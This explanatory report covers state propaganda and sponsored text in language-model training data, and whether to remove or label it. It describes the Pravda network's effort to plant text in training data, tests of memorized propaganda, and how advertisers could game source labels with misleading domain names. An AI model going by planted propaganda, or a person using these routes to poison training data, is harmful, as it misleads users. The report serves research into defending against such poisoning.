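Li and colleagues also tested how adding state media to a model's prompt affects its answers. They used retrieval, in which a program searches a collection for passages similar to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The questions came from BorderLines, an existing test with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. Each question asks which claimant country a territory belongs to, and the test presents it in English and in the claimants' languages.

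The researchers used articles either in English, which they treat as aimed at foreigners, or in the country's own language. The program searched either one country's outlets or a pool of outlets from all the claimants. In the one-country setting, it retrieved only Russian state media for a question about Crimea in Russian, and only Ukrainian state media for the same question in Ukrainian. The researchers tested four models, including GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B.

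To measure how far a model favours whoever is asking, Li and colleagues compare its answers with Wikipedia's. If C is the rate of agreement when the question is in the language of the country that controls the territory, and N is the rate in the other claimants' languages, the gap is

Δ = (C − N) / N

A model that agrees with Wikipedia 80% of the time in the controlling country's language and 40% of the time in the others has a gap of 100%. When English articles from one country's outlets were retrieved for each question, the gap exceeded 100% for Llama and Cohere's Command-R. English articles widened the gap more than articles in the country's own language did. Governments may write more one-sidedly for foreigners, or models may give more weight to English text. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

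Every model gave more consistent answers across languages and had a smaller gap when it retrieved from a pool of all the claimants' media, but this pool also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. Retrieval lowered the English answers' agreement with Wikipedia in eight of the 16 combinations of model and state media setting, raised it in two and made little difference in six. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised agreement in seven of eight cases, but this result is less impressive because Wikipedia also supplied the answer key.

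The experiment tests influence better than it tests honesty, because each model had to pick one country. An honest answer about Crimea would explain that Russia controls it, Ukraine claims it, and most governments recognize Ukraine's claim. A model that names the same country in every language scores well on consistency even though none of its answers mention the dispute.

The results suggest why labels might help with contested claims. Russian-controlled outlets write that Crimea "rejoined Russia", and Ukrainian ones write that Russia annexed it. A model trained on both versions without labels has to repeat one or blend them. With labels, it could attribute each version to the government that promotes it. But Li and colleagues didn't compare labelled with unlabelled articles, and all four models date from 2024.

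Pooling also doesn't guarantee balance. In a separate study, Li and colleagues compared 215,984 English articles from Russian state-controlled media with 4,066 from Ukrainian state-controlled media. When they sorted the facts into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 had facts only from the Russian side. On those topics, a model would have no Ukrainian state article to compare with the Russian ones, so it would have to rely on other sources or on a label.

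### The Pravda network and other planted text

State Media Monitor lists outlets that publish under their own names. Russia also has less open channels. The best known is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish propaganda in dozens of languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) cites investigators who counted more than 190 sites and 3.6 million articles in 2024. The investigators concluded that the network's main aim was to get its text into AI training data, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

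The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, checked in April 2026 whether such text had reached Common Crawl. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reports that the number of archived pages from the network's English-language site rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. The site is easy to archive because it allows crawlers and gives them a full directory of its pages. However, 40,000 pages is 0.002% of a single monthly crawl, which has about 2 billion pages.

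The lab then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, had memorized propaganda. It prompted the base version, which has had no training as a chatbot, with the openings of known texts, much as Waight and colleagues did.

| Text | Copies in Common Crawl | Completed by the model? |
|---|---|---|
| RT article on supposed US biolabs in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 in 2023 | Almost word for word |
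| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, March 2023 | Archived | Almost word for word |
| RRN, a site in Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Articles on Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms' sites | Pages without text | No |
| Pravda network | About 40,000 English pages | Too recent to test |

Common Crawl archived empty pages from the Glassbridge sites because they load their text with a script that runs in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl doesn't run such scripts. It did archive RRN's articles. Llama failed to complete them, which DFRLab takes as a sign that Meta, Llama's developer, filtered them out of the training data. That may be right, but models mostly memorize text that appears many times in their training data, so Llama could have trained on each RRN article once and still failed the test.

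CGTN's press release is the clearest case here of paid text that reached a model. It promoted CGTN's documentary about the Iraq War at the time of President Biden's Summit for Democracy. Companies and governments pay services to circulate such releases, and the Glassbridge sites also carry them in a form Common Crawl can read. Llama also reproduced the phone numbers and web addresses of firms that had issued announcements through Glassbridge-linked PR companies. A press release normally names its issuer, so a dataset builder could often take a sponsor label from the text, but a list of state outlets' addresses would miss the copies on other sites.

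DFRLab predicts that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew" future models' answers. Its evidence doesn't support that much confidence, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its text. Tests of current chatbots give mixed results, and most of these tests can't separate the effect of training from that of web search.

For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Greene and Shapiro put 6,000 questions about Ukraine to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were drawn from those narratives. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news far more often. By contrast, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested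 or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of its 128 answers.

The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference. The Global Disinformation Index picked topics with little or no mainstream coverage, where a model that searches the web finds mainly the planted articles. Labelling sources would help most on these topics, because the model has nothing else to check the claim against. The organization accepts that a model may cite a hostile state's site if it names the source clearly and adds context. It also suggests a regularly updated list of sites to exclude.

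### Removal in practice

Some developers prefer to remove the text before training. The best-documented example is TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model that the Latvian company Tilde trained on 34 European languages. Bergmanis and colleagues believe that nobody had filtered training data for state propaganda in this way before.

To remove it, they first blocked whole domains in every language, including the Pravda network, outlets under EU sanctions and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. The remaining Russian text contained a good deal of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material, so they had a program sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

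Bergmanis and colleagues describe blocking the domains as a legal duty. The EU rules they cite ban broadcasting and distributing the sanctioned outlets' content, but it's less clear that training a model on old copies would break those rules. If it would, a European developer can't choose to label these outlets instead of blocking them.

Their case for the topic filter is that most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, where publicly opposing the war can bring up to 15 years in prison. If nearly every Russian page on the war supports it, that agreement reflects the law at least as much as what people think. A model can't separate the two by counting pages. Labelling every state outlet wouldn't solve the problem, because private citizens write under the same law.

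But vocabulary doesn't reliably indicate opinion. A Russian exile's article condemning the invasion uses many of the same words as a state article praising it, so the filter is likely to delete both. Censorship has already made articles like the exile's scarce, so deleting more of them is a serious loss. The same applies to articles by gay Russians about their lives. Filters that target harmful text have had similar side effects. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested several and found that they removed mentions of women more than of any other group.

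Bergmanis and colleagues accept that they may have lost social and cultural detail, for example from Russian forums. Suitable tests for political bias don't exist for most of their languages, so they ran none, and nobody knows whether the filtering worked. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda.

Developers' intentions are a poor substitute for such a test. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four models, including three that other developers had made by further training Google's Gemma 3 for particular languages. It tested them in Ukrainian, Russian and English on ten wartime narratives. When the questions were in Russian, a model adapted for Ukrainian resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one adapted for Russian rejected it most firmly. Four models and ten narratives are a small sample, and these developers weren't trying to filter out propaganda.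 The result still shows that a developer can't predict a model's politics from the culture behind its training text.

There is better evidence that removing text about a subject makes a model ignorant of it. As a test case, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining data in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their largest filtered models did as badly on medical text as if they had been trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing individual tokens did less damage to other knowledge than removing whole documents, which suggests that a developer could cut a propaganda passage and keep the rest of the page.

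Filtering training data is meant to keep a model ignorant of dangerous knowledge, but keeping it ignorant of propaganda has drawbacks as well as benefits. People will ask a model what Russia says about Crimea or whether a story about biolabs is true. If the claim was not in its training data, the model has to rely on whatever a web search returns, which for neglected topics may be the Pravda network.

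### What removing and labelling each lose

Both remedies depend on finding the text, and lists of outlets identify only part of it. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 results in nine languages from searches related to twenty Russian propaganda narratives. They judged that 388 supported a narrative. A blocklist of known propaganda sites missed most of these, because many were on mainstream sites.

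Judging documents by their content works better but still produces many errors. The best language model that Tonneau and colleagues tested scored 0.73 on F1, a measure that combines the share of propaganda a method finds with the share of its flagged documents that are propaganda. If both shares were 0.73, the model would miss 105 of the 388 propaganda documents and wrongly flag another 105. Some of these apparent errors may be the coders' mistakes, since the coders agreed with one another only moderately. Both people and smaller models tended to misclassify articles about a narrative as supporting it.

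Under either remedy, a document the builder misses stays in the training data without a warning. The remedies differ in what happens to the documents the builder flags.

| Flagged document | If the builder removes it | If the builder labels it |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | The model doesn't learn the claim from it | The model can learn who makes the claim, but may also come to believe it |
| Ordinary facts from a state outlet | The model loses them | The model keeps them, perhaps with too much doubt |
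| Honest article, flagged by mistake | The model loses it | The model keeps it with a misleading label |

The share of text lost through removal depends heavily on the language. Deleting every controlled outlet would remove about 0.2% of the pages in an English dataset but at least 10% in a Uyghur one, and Uyghur has only 166,000 pages to begin with. Developers usually worry less about removing text, because filtered data tends to produce better models. But *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models with enough training can do better on less filtered data. Its experiments tested quality filters rather than the removal of propaganda, but they weaken the argument that a developer must delete doubtful text to get a capable model.

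Removing the outlets' text also avoids the open question of whether a model will use a label at all. A developer who can't test this and mainly wants to limit the harm has good reason to remove the text.

The best choice probably differs between sources. The Pravda network mostly repeats what Russian state outlets and their allies have already published, so deleting its known domains loses little and keeps repetition from giving those claims extra weight. RT, Xinhua and VOA are primary sources for what their governments want people to believe, and they also report plenty of ordinary news. A dated label naming the owner looks better than deletion for these outlets, if models can learn to use it. Filtering by topic is the hardest to defend, because it removes a government's critics along with its propaganda.

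## Where sponsor labels could come from

The advertiser, the writer and the publisher usually know who paid for an article, but the dataset builder usually doesn't. To fill in a sponsor label, the builder can copy a declaration from one of them or use a program to estimate from the wording whether someone paid. A declaration can identify the payer, which is often impossible from the wording alone, but the people who know may prefer not to disclose it.

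### Disclosure laws

In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans advertorials that don't make clear that a business paid for them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive advertising. Under this ban, anyone paid to post about a brand on social media must disclose the payment clearly, and since 2019 the disclosure should come at the start of the post (Ershov, He and Seiler, 2025, *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*).

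The words "Paid post" above the Norvane article would probably satisfy both laws. But these laws concern what a human reader notices, and neither requires the publisher to put anything in the page's code.

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act is more useful to a dataset builder. People who register as agents of a foreign government or company must add a statement to the material they distribute, as *China Daily*'s American distributor does, and file a copy with the Justice Department. The statement doesn't have to be machine-readable, and most filings are PDFs. Still, each filed copy is a text with a known sponsor, so a builder could search a crawl for matching passages, as Waight and colleagues did with government scripts. The act covers only activity in the United States, so it wouldn't have helped with the *Daily Telegraph*'s China Watch pages.

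### The EU's register of political advertisements

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 requires every political advertisement to have a label that names the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. The label must stay in place when others pass the advertisement on. The regulation also requires a longer transparency notice that states how much was spent, whether the money was public or private, and whether it came from inside or outside the EU. Online publishers must provide the notice in a machine-readable format, and all but the smallest must keep it for seven years.

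The notice also distinguishes the sponsor from the payer, which a single "sponsor" field would not do. The sponsor is the person who requested the advertisement or on whose behalf it was published, and the notice must also name the payer if that is someone else. In a case like the columns that Jack Abramoff bought, his clients would be the sponsors and Abramoff the payer.

The regulation also sets up a public register of online political advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/818* (2026) specifies that each record contains the advertisement's text or something else that identifies it, its permanent web address if it has one, and the contents of the transparency notice. A publisher that corrects a record keeps the old identifier and adds a new version number, so earlier and later declarations remain distinct. A dataset builder could look up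 a crawled page by its address or wording and copy the payer's name from the record into a sponsor label.

It is too early to do this on a large scale. The rules have applied in full since October 2025, but according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, the register opened only as a pilot on October 12, 2026.

Even a complete register would cover only a small part of sponsored text. A message counts as political if it comes from a political actor, or if it is likely and designed to influence a vote or a law. A paid article urging readers to support heat-pump subsidies before a vote would probably qualify, but Norvane's article about homeowners giving up gas probably wouldn't. Google and Meta also stopped selling political advertising in the EU when the rules took effect. Liberties, a European civil-liberties group, argues that the rules still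 apply to a platform with such a ban if political ads run anyway. It warns that the register would be less effective if it left out ads that a platform published, earned money from and later removed.

Dataset builders may find the register more reliable than the label on the page. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1410* (2025) lets websites show the label in a pop-up or overlay, as long as the sponsor's name is visible without a click. If a script adds the pop-up after the page loads, Common Crawl's copy won't include it.

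### Markup in the page's code

Publishers can also mark paid material in a page's code, where readers don't see it. Most of them do this for search engines. In its instructions for outbound links, Google asks site owners to add the value "sponsored" to the code of any link that is an advertisement or paid placement. In the Norvane article, the link behind the logo should have this value.

The "sponsored" value records that someone paid for the link, not necessarily for the page. A reviewer who buys a heat pump, tests it honestly and earns a commission when readers order one still has to mark the link as sponsored. The link's destination often shows who paid, but a paid article with no links can't be marked this way.

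The value is also rare. HTTP Archive (2025), a project that surveys how websites are built, found it on 0.5% of mobile pages, compared with 32.3% for the older value "nofollow". Site owners use "nofollow" for any link they don't want to vouch for, so it is a poor basis for a sponsor label. The newer value is rare even though Google (2021) warned that it could act against sites that fail to tag commercial links. Such action can make a site lose its place in search results.

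Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages to search engines, has a more suitable mark that has never become a settled standard. Its type "AdvertiserContentArticle" covers articles that an outside party paid to place or ordered to its own specifications, and the publisher can name the payer with the general "sponsor" property. With both, the *Courier* could put a complete sponsor label in the page's code. *Markup for News*, schema.org's guide for publishers, still lists the type as "pending", but the guide describes the vocabulary as of early 2017. Before relying on the type, a builder can check how widely it is used. In June 2026, Google and schema.org began publishing monthly figures that give a range for the number of domains using each term, as described in *Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset* (2026).

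If publishers did use the type, the raw crawl would preserve it. About half of the home pages in HTTP Archive's survey have structured data of this kind, and only about 2% of pages add it with a script. A builder could therefore read the label in the WARC files but not in C4, which keeps only the web address as a clue. According to a guide from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Wired* puts paid articles in a URL folder called "sponsored", as the *Telegraph* did.

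C2PA, a standard from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, attaches a signed record to a file, stating where the file came from and how it has been edited. The signature lets anyone detect later changes to the record. Camera makers and AI companies use C2PA mainly for images, video and audio. It has no dedicated field for a sponsor, although a publisher could add a custom one.

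A signed record can also be false. If the *Courier* signed a record that named Dana Reyes as the author, the signature would prove that the *Courier* had made the claim, but the claim would still be wrong. A more basic obstacle for web text is that the record usually sits inside an image or video file, and a pipeline that extracts text discards those files.

### Detecting advertisements by their wording

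If nobody has declared a payment, a builder can train a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort new texts. Examples of hidden payments are hard to find because advertisers don't report them. Ershov and colleagues faced this problem with 101.5 million Twitter posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned any of 268 large brands. Only 773,393 had a disclosure such as "#ad".

They used these disclosed advertisements as their examples of sponsored posts. As examples of unpaid posts, they used posts without a disclosure that contained at least one of the 20 phrases most typical of such posts, such as "laugh out loud", and none of the 20 most typical of advertisements, such as "limited edition". They deleted all of these phrases before training, so the classifier had to learn from the rest of the wording.

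This method assumes that disclosed and hidden advertisements use the same language. Ershov and colleagues find this reasonable because brands dictate much of the wording and the risk of detection is so low that nobody needs to disguise an advertisement. But they can't test the assumption directly, and they accept that brands may leave the most natural-sounding posts undisclosed, in which case the classifier would miss more hidden advertisements.

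On examples held back for testing, the classifier wrongly flagged 8.2% of unpaid posts and missed 10.8% of advertisements. It then flagged 24% of the remaining undisclosed posts. To allow for its mistakes, let s be the true share of advertisements among them. The flagged share is

0.240 = 0.892 × s + 0.082 × (1 − s)

which gives s ≈ 0.195. By this estimate the collection had about 19 million hidden advertisements, or 96% of all its advertisements. A version that the researchers designed to undercount them still gave 82%.

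The two error rates apply to the kinds of posts the researchers chose as examples, and may differ for real hidden advertisements. *Closing the Loop* (Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring the rates for real ones, using 1,283 Instagram posts that people labeled by hand, including many undisclosed advertisements. Two classifiers trained on disclosed advertisements found only 29% and 11% of the undisclosed ones. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, given only instructions and a few examples in a prompt, found 89%.

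GPT-3.5's result looks much better than it is. The researchers told it to choose "sponsored" when in doubt, and their published scores imply that it also flagged about 48% of the posts that people had judged unsponsored. Today's models would probably make fewer mistakes, but no model can detect a payment that left no trace in the text.

The two trained classifiers' poor results don't necessarily refute the assumption about language. Bertaglia and colleagues used a random sample of posts without disclosures as examples of unsponsored posts, but many of those were probably hidden advertisements, so the classifiers may have learned to treat hidden advertisements as ordinary posts. The correct labels are also uncertain. When four people labelled the same 50 posts, they all agreed on only about half. In a separate survey by Ershov and colleagues, 34% of respondents failed to recognize advertisements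 once the disclosures were removed.

### False alarms when few articles are sponsored

A classifier that wrongly flags 8.2% of unpaid articles can get most of its sponsor labels wrong when few articles are paid. Suppose a builder runs a classifier on 100,000 news articles, of which 1,000 are paid, and its error rates match those in the Twitter study. It correctly flags 892 of the paid articles and wrongly flags 8,118 of the other 99,000. Only 892 of the 9,010 flagged articles, or about 10%, are paid.

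| Paid articles per 100,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 892 | 8,118 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 8,920 | 7,380 | 55% |
| 20,000 | 17,840 | 6,560 | 73% |

On Twitter, where about a fifth of the posts without a disclosure were advertisements, most of the flags were probably correct. Nobody knows the share of paid articles in web news, but if it is near 1%, a classifier with the same error rates would put nine out of ten "sponsored" labels on articles that nobody had paid for. Getting nine out of ten labels right at that share would require a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Error rates could also be higher for news articles than for tweets, because advertorial writers imitate journalism.

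In the first row of the table, the label "sponsored" is usually false. A label that gives a probability, such as "flagged by a classifier, about 10% likely to be paid", would be more accurate. It is unclear whether a model could learn anything from such a weak label.

The same classifier can be better at counting advertisements than at labelling them, since the researchers' correction subtracts the expected number of false alarms from the total. But when advertisements are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can distort the count. If the true rate were 9.0% and the builder assumed 8.2%, the classifier would flag about 9,000 articles in a collection of 100,000 with no paid articles, and the builder would conclude that about 1% were paid.

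Training models on the classifier's labels could also make the classifier less accurate. Ershov and colleagues' assumption holds best while sponsors have no reason to disguise their language. If models discounted every text that read like an advertisement, sponsors would pay for articles that didn't read like advertisements.

Repeated wording may be harder to disguise, because a sponsor who wants the same message in many places often supplies a script. In the Twitter data, positive posts with identical wording had higher sponsorship scores than unique posts with similar sentiment. A builder could use this repetition to choose which texts to investigate, though it doesn't prove that anyone paid.

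### What developers must publish

The EU and California both require developers to publish information about their training data, but neither asks about sponsorship.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The template covers the main public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data, along with the steps taken to respect copyright and remove illegal content. Large developers must list the top 10% of crawled domains by the amount of content collected. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and the act gives developers of older models until August 2027 to comply. The act scheduled the Commission's enforcement powers to begin in August 2026.

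A list of domains could show that a developer had trained on the *Courier*, but not that Norvane had paid for twelve of its articles. It would also probably miss most of the small, short-lived advertorial domains that Papadogiannakis and colleagues identified, since few of them would have enough text to reach the top 10%.

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, days after the AI company xAI sued to strike it down. It requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the types of data, the collection period and any cleaning. Developers must also disclose whether they bought or licensed the data. This covers payments from the developer to the data's owner, so it doesn't show whether an advertiser paid for the text.

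Regulators could add questions about sponsorship without requiring developers to label every page. For example, they could ask whether the developer kept disclosure notices, whether it searched for hidden advertisements, and what share of its documents had a known payer. The answers would at least show whether the developer had tried to identify sponsored content.

Developers may soon have some sponsorship records of their own. A company that sells advertising inside its chatbot's answers knows which passages are advertisements and who bought them. Wu and Bao (2025), in the position paper *Advertising in AI systems*, consider what happens if the company later trains a model on those conversations. Without labels, the model may lose the information that the passages were sponsored but continue to favour the products. If the company deletes the passages, users' replies will refer to missing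 text, which could teach the model to make things up.

Wu and Bao propose putting tags around sponsored text when it enters the model's prompt, and recording which source contributed to each part of the answer. They didn't test the proposal. But a developer could keep the tags in stored conversations, where they would be some of the most accurate sponsor labels and some of the easiest to collect.

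### Why sponsors would hide the label

If models discount labelled text, a sponsor has a reason to avoid the label. The earlier product-review calculation, in which half of the articles are sponsored, can be used to quantify this incentive. A reader who sees praise in a labelled article should assign a probability of 0.51 that the product is good. The table gives the correct probability after unlabelled praise as disclosure becomes more common.

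| Sponsored articles with a label | Probability of "good" after unlabelled praise | Gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 96% | 0.78 | 0.27 |

Sponsors gain most from hiding a payment when nearly everyone else discloses, because the hidden advertisement then appears among articles that really are independent. As a labelling scheme improves, sponsors therefore have more reason to cheat. Removing labelled articles from the training data creates almost the same incentive, since it leaves the reader at 0.50.

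The first row shows how a missing label can mislead. If only 4% of sponsored articles have labels, as on Twitter, a reader who takes "no label" to mean "independent" will assign 0.80 to unlabelled praise when the correct figure is 0.62. The correct figure without any labels is 0.61, so the scheme would add almost no information and would make that reader much too confident.

The sponsors who do disclose aren't a random sample either. Ershov and colleagues found that younger brands with many followers hid more of their advertisements. When the FTC asked for disclosures at the start of posts, only nine of the 268 brands clearly complied. Those nine, which included Best Buy and Disney, also began to disclose a larger share of their advertising. A model that learned from such labels could give less weight to claims from established companies that obey the rules than to claims from newer ones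 that don't.

A blank sponsor field can mean that somebody checked and found no sponsor, or that nobody looked. A dataset builder could instead enter the payer's name, "the publisher states that nobody paid" or "unknown". Most of the web would then be labelled "unknown", including most hidden advertisements. A hidden advertisement could be labelled as unpaid only if its publisher lied.

This hurts honest writers who never hear of the scheme. Suppose half of the independent reviewers declare that nobody paid them, and all the sponsored writers stay silent. Praise from a source marked "unknown" is then worth 0.57, down from 0.61, even when it comes from an independent reviewer. The drop would encourage the remaining independent reviewers to declare too, but a retired engineer who blogs about heating may not know that the declaration exists.

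A declaration is also worth little unless lying is expensive. A fine deters a company only if

chance of detection × fine > gain from hiding

If hiding an advertisement is worth $50,000, a $1 million fine deters it only when the chance of detection exceeds 5%. US enforcement has been much weaker. As of early 2025, according to Ershov and colleagues, the FTC had never fined an influencer and had fined only one brand, the tea and skincare company Teami, which paid $1 million, about the price of four celebrity posts. The average brand's share of hidden advertisements fell only from 98% in 2014 to 94% in 2021.

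Stricter rules may work better. German Instagram influencers face strict regulation, and an earlier study cited by Ershov and colleagues found that 40% to 60% of their advertisements had no disclosure. The two studies covered different platforms and used different methods, so the law may explain only part of the difference.

Dataset builders could penalize false declarations without waiting for a regulator, much as Google can penalize unmarked links. If a journalist or a court showed that the *Courier* had hidden a payment, the builder could change all of the site's "nobody paid" declarations to "unknown" in the next version of the dataset. The *Courier* might not care, and many publishers would rather keep their text out of training data. But Norvane would have less reason to buy articles there if it was paying partly to influence what models say about heat pumps.

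## Training with the web address in front of each document

The simplest way to use a sponsor label in training is metadata conditioning, which means placing the label in front of the document during pretraining. Researchers have tested this mostly with web addresses, because nearly every page in a crawl already has one.

The forerunner is CTRL, a 2019 language model by Keskar and colleagues. They put "control codes", such as the domain a text came from, in front of the training documents. Users could then put a code in front of a prompt to choose what kind of text the model produced. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues also wanted to know whether training with addresses makes a model better at ordinary tasks, even when the prompt has no address. They call their method MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown".

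### How MeCo works

For the first 90% of training, each document begins with a line with its domain, followed by a blank line and the text. A Wikipedia page begins "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The Norvane article would begin with the *Ellery Courier*'s domain, just like the newspaper's own reporting.

The model can use the web address to help predict the document, but the training program counts its errors only on the document's tokens. In early trials, Gao and colleagues found that also counting errors on the address slightly lowered the model's scores.

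The last 10% of training is the cooldown, which uses ordinary documents without addresses. People rarely type a web address before a question, so the model has to work without one.

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model p(text), the probability of a text when nothing is known about its origin. With addresses, the model learns p(text | source), the probability of a text given where it came from:

log p(text | source) = Σ log p(token t | source, tokens 1 to t−1)

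The only change from ordinary next-token prediction is the source to the right of the bar, and it lets the model make different predictions for different sources. Suppose half of all articles about heat pumps are paid, and the sentence "A heat pump cuts your heating bill by" continues with "half" in 90% of the paid articles and 20% of the independent ones. If the model has no other clue, ordinary training teaches it to give "half" a probability of 0.55. Training with accurate labels would teach it to give "half" a probability of 0.90 after a "paid" label and 0.20 after an "independent" label.

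In the cooldown, the same mixture of articles arrives without labels. The best prediction is then an average over the sources, weighted by how common each one is:

p(text) = Σ p(source) × p(text | source) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.55

After the cooldown, an address in the prompt still changes a MeCo model's output, so the model has kept its separate predictions for different addresses. But a question without a label gets a blend of them, the same blend that a model never trained on labels would predict. Sponsor labels used in this way might therefore do little to reduce Norvane's influence on the answer when someone asks about heat pumps without a label.

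A developer could try to fix this by putting the "independent" label in front of every user's question, or by leaving the paid articles out of the last 10% of training so that the model trains on them only with a label attached. Gao and colleagues had no sponsor labels, so they tested neither.

### What the addresses improved

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 160 billion tokens from the DataComp-LM project. They scored the models on ten tests of school knowledge, common sense and similar skills. Each prompt contained five solved examples and no web address.

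| Training | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| No addresses, best 70% of a larger pool of documents | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| No addresses, 50% more data | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| MeCo | 56.7 | 38.5 |
| Addresses on a random 90% of documents throughout | 56.4 | 39.9 |
| Addresses throughout, no cooldown | 50.3 | 41.0 |

A one-point gain is small, but it was enough for MeCo to match a model trained on 50% more text, and MeCo needed no extra computation. Training on the additional text took 768 more hours of processor time.

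Gao and colleagues had the resources to train each model only once. To estimate how much scores vary by chance, they repeated the last tenth of the ordinary training with three different sets of documents, and the average scores varied by only about 0.1 points. This probably understates the variation, because the three runs shared their first 90%. Better evidence that the benefit wasn't due to chance is that addresses also helped on two other datasets, by 1.1 points on C4 and 0.8 on RefinedWeb. Addresses added 0.6 points for models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but only 0.2 for one with 600 million.

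Without a cooldown, the average score fell to 50.3, and two of the ten tests accounted for about three quarters of the net drop. Scores fell from 64.8 to 37.2 on a test of common sense and from 42.7 to 28.8 on a set of hard science questions.

TruthfulQA is the test most relevant to source labelling. It asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions, so a model that has learned to prefer better sources should do well on it. The rise from 35.2 to 38.5 is weak evidence that web addresses make a model more truthful. The score fell from 39.2 to 37.9 at 600 million parameters and from 38.1 to 36.4 at 3 billion, and barely changed at 8 billion. The model without a cooldown had the worst average but the best TruthfulQA score. The ordinary model scored 39.1 after a tenth of its training and 35.2 at the end, so a high score can mean that a model has learned less.

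In the 1.6-billion-parameter models, the gain appeared on all three datasets and reached 7.5 points on C4. But when Gao and colleagues used full addresses, which include the domain and more detail, the score was only 35.6. If the gain came from the model using the source to estimate a document's reliability, the extra detail shouldn't have removed it.

### Steering with real and invented addresses

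A user can also steer a trained model by putting an address in front of a prompt, as with CTRL's codes. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable address for each of the ten tests, such as factquizmaster.com for a set of science facts. They did not try alternatives. The addresses raised the MeCo model's average from 56.7 to 57.2 and the ordinary model's only from 55.7 to 55.8.

Real addresses had larger effects when the prompt contained no solved examples. On the common-sense test, the MeCo model scored 54.7 without an address, 60.9 with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address also made both models' output less toxic, especially the MeCo model's.

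An invented address can work only through its words and word parts, since the model has never trained on a page from that site. An advertiser could exploit this by registering a domain with "fact" or "independent" in its name. A model that responds to those words would treat the advertiser's pages too much like a reference site's. The ordinary model responds to such words too. Putting factcheckfun.com in front of the TruthfulQA questions raised its score by 1.9 points and the MeCo model's by 1.6.

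The effect of a label can also be exaggerated or reversed. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compute the model's score for each possible next token twice, with and without the label, and combine the two:

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

If γ is 0, the label has no effect, and if γ is 1, the result is the same as for an ordinary labelled prompt. Higher values amplify the label's effect. With γ at 1.5 and a label for health articles, GPT-4o rated a model's continuations of 50 health prompts at 9.07 out of 10 on average, up from 8.01 without the label. The same procedure did not help a model trained without labels.

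A label controls what kind of text the model produces, but doesn't make that text true. The model, given a label for fashion blogs and γ at 4, wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry". Another model, given the address of a medical news site, wrote that insulin and the X-ray were discovered in Paris, though neither was.

A negative γ pushes the model away from the label, so sponsor labels could be used to steer it away from sponsored text. In the heat-pump example, suppose "half" has only one alternative. Steering away from "paid" with γ at −0.8 would lower the probability of "half" from 0.55 to about 0.20, the figure for independent articles. At −1 it would fall to 0.14, lower than in any of the text the model trained on. A developer wouldn't know the right value of γ in advance, and it would probably differ between claims.

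### Random strings in place of addresses

In their experiment most informative about sponsor labels, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string. Every Wikipedia page had the same string in front of it, and every *Guardian* page had another. The model could learn which documents belonged together, but the label contained no words describing the source.

| Label in front of each document | Example | Average of ten tests |
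|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.7 |
| Domain | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Random string for each domain | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| Full address | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 |
| Topic written by a language model | Technology leader biography | 56.6 |
| Domain for the 2% most common, "unknown" for the rest | en.wikipedia.org or unknown | 56.3 |
| Ending of the domain | org | 56.2 |

Random strings worked as well as real addresses. Gao and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from grouping documents, and that the label doesn't need to be meaningful.

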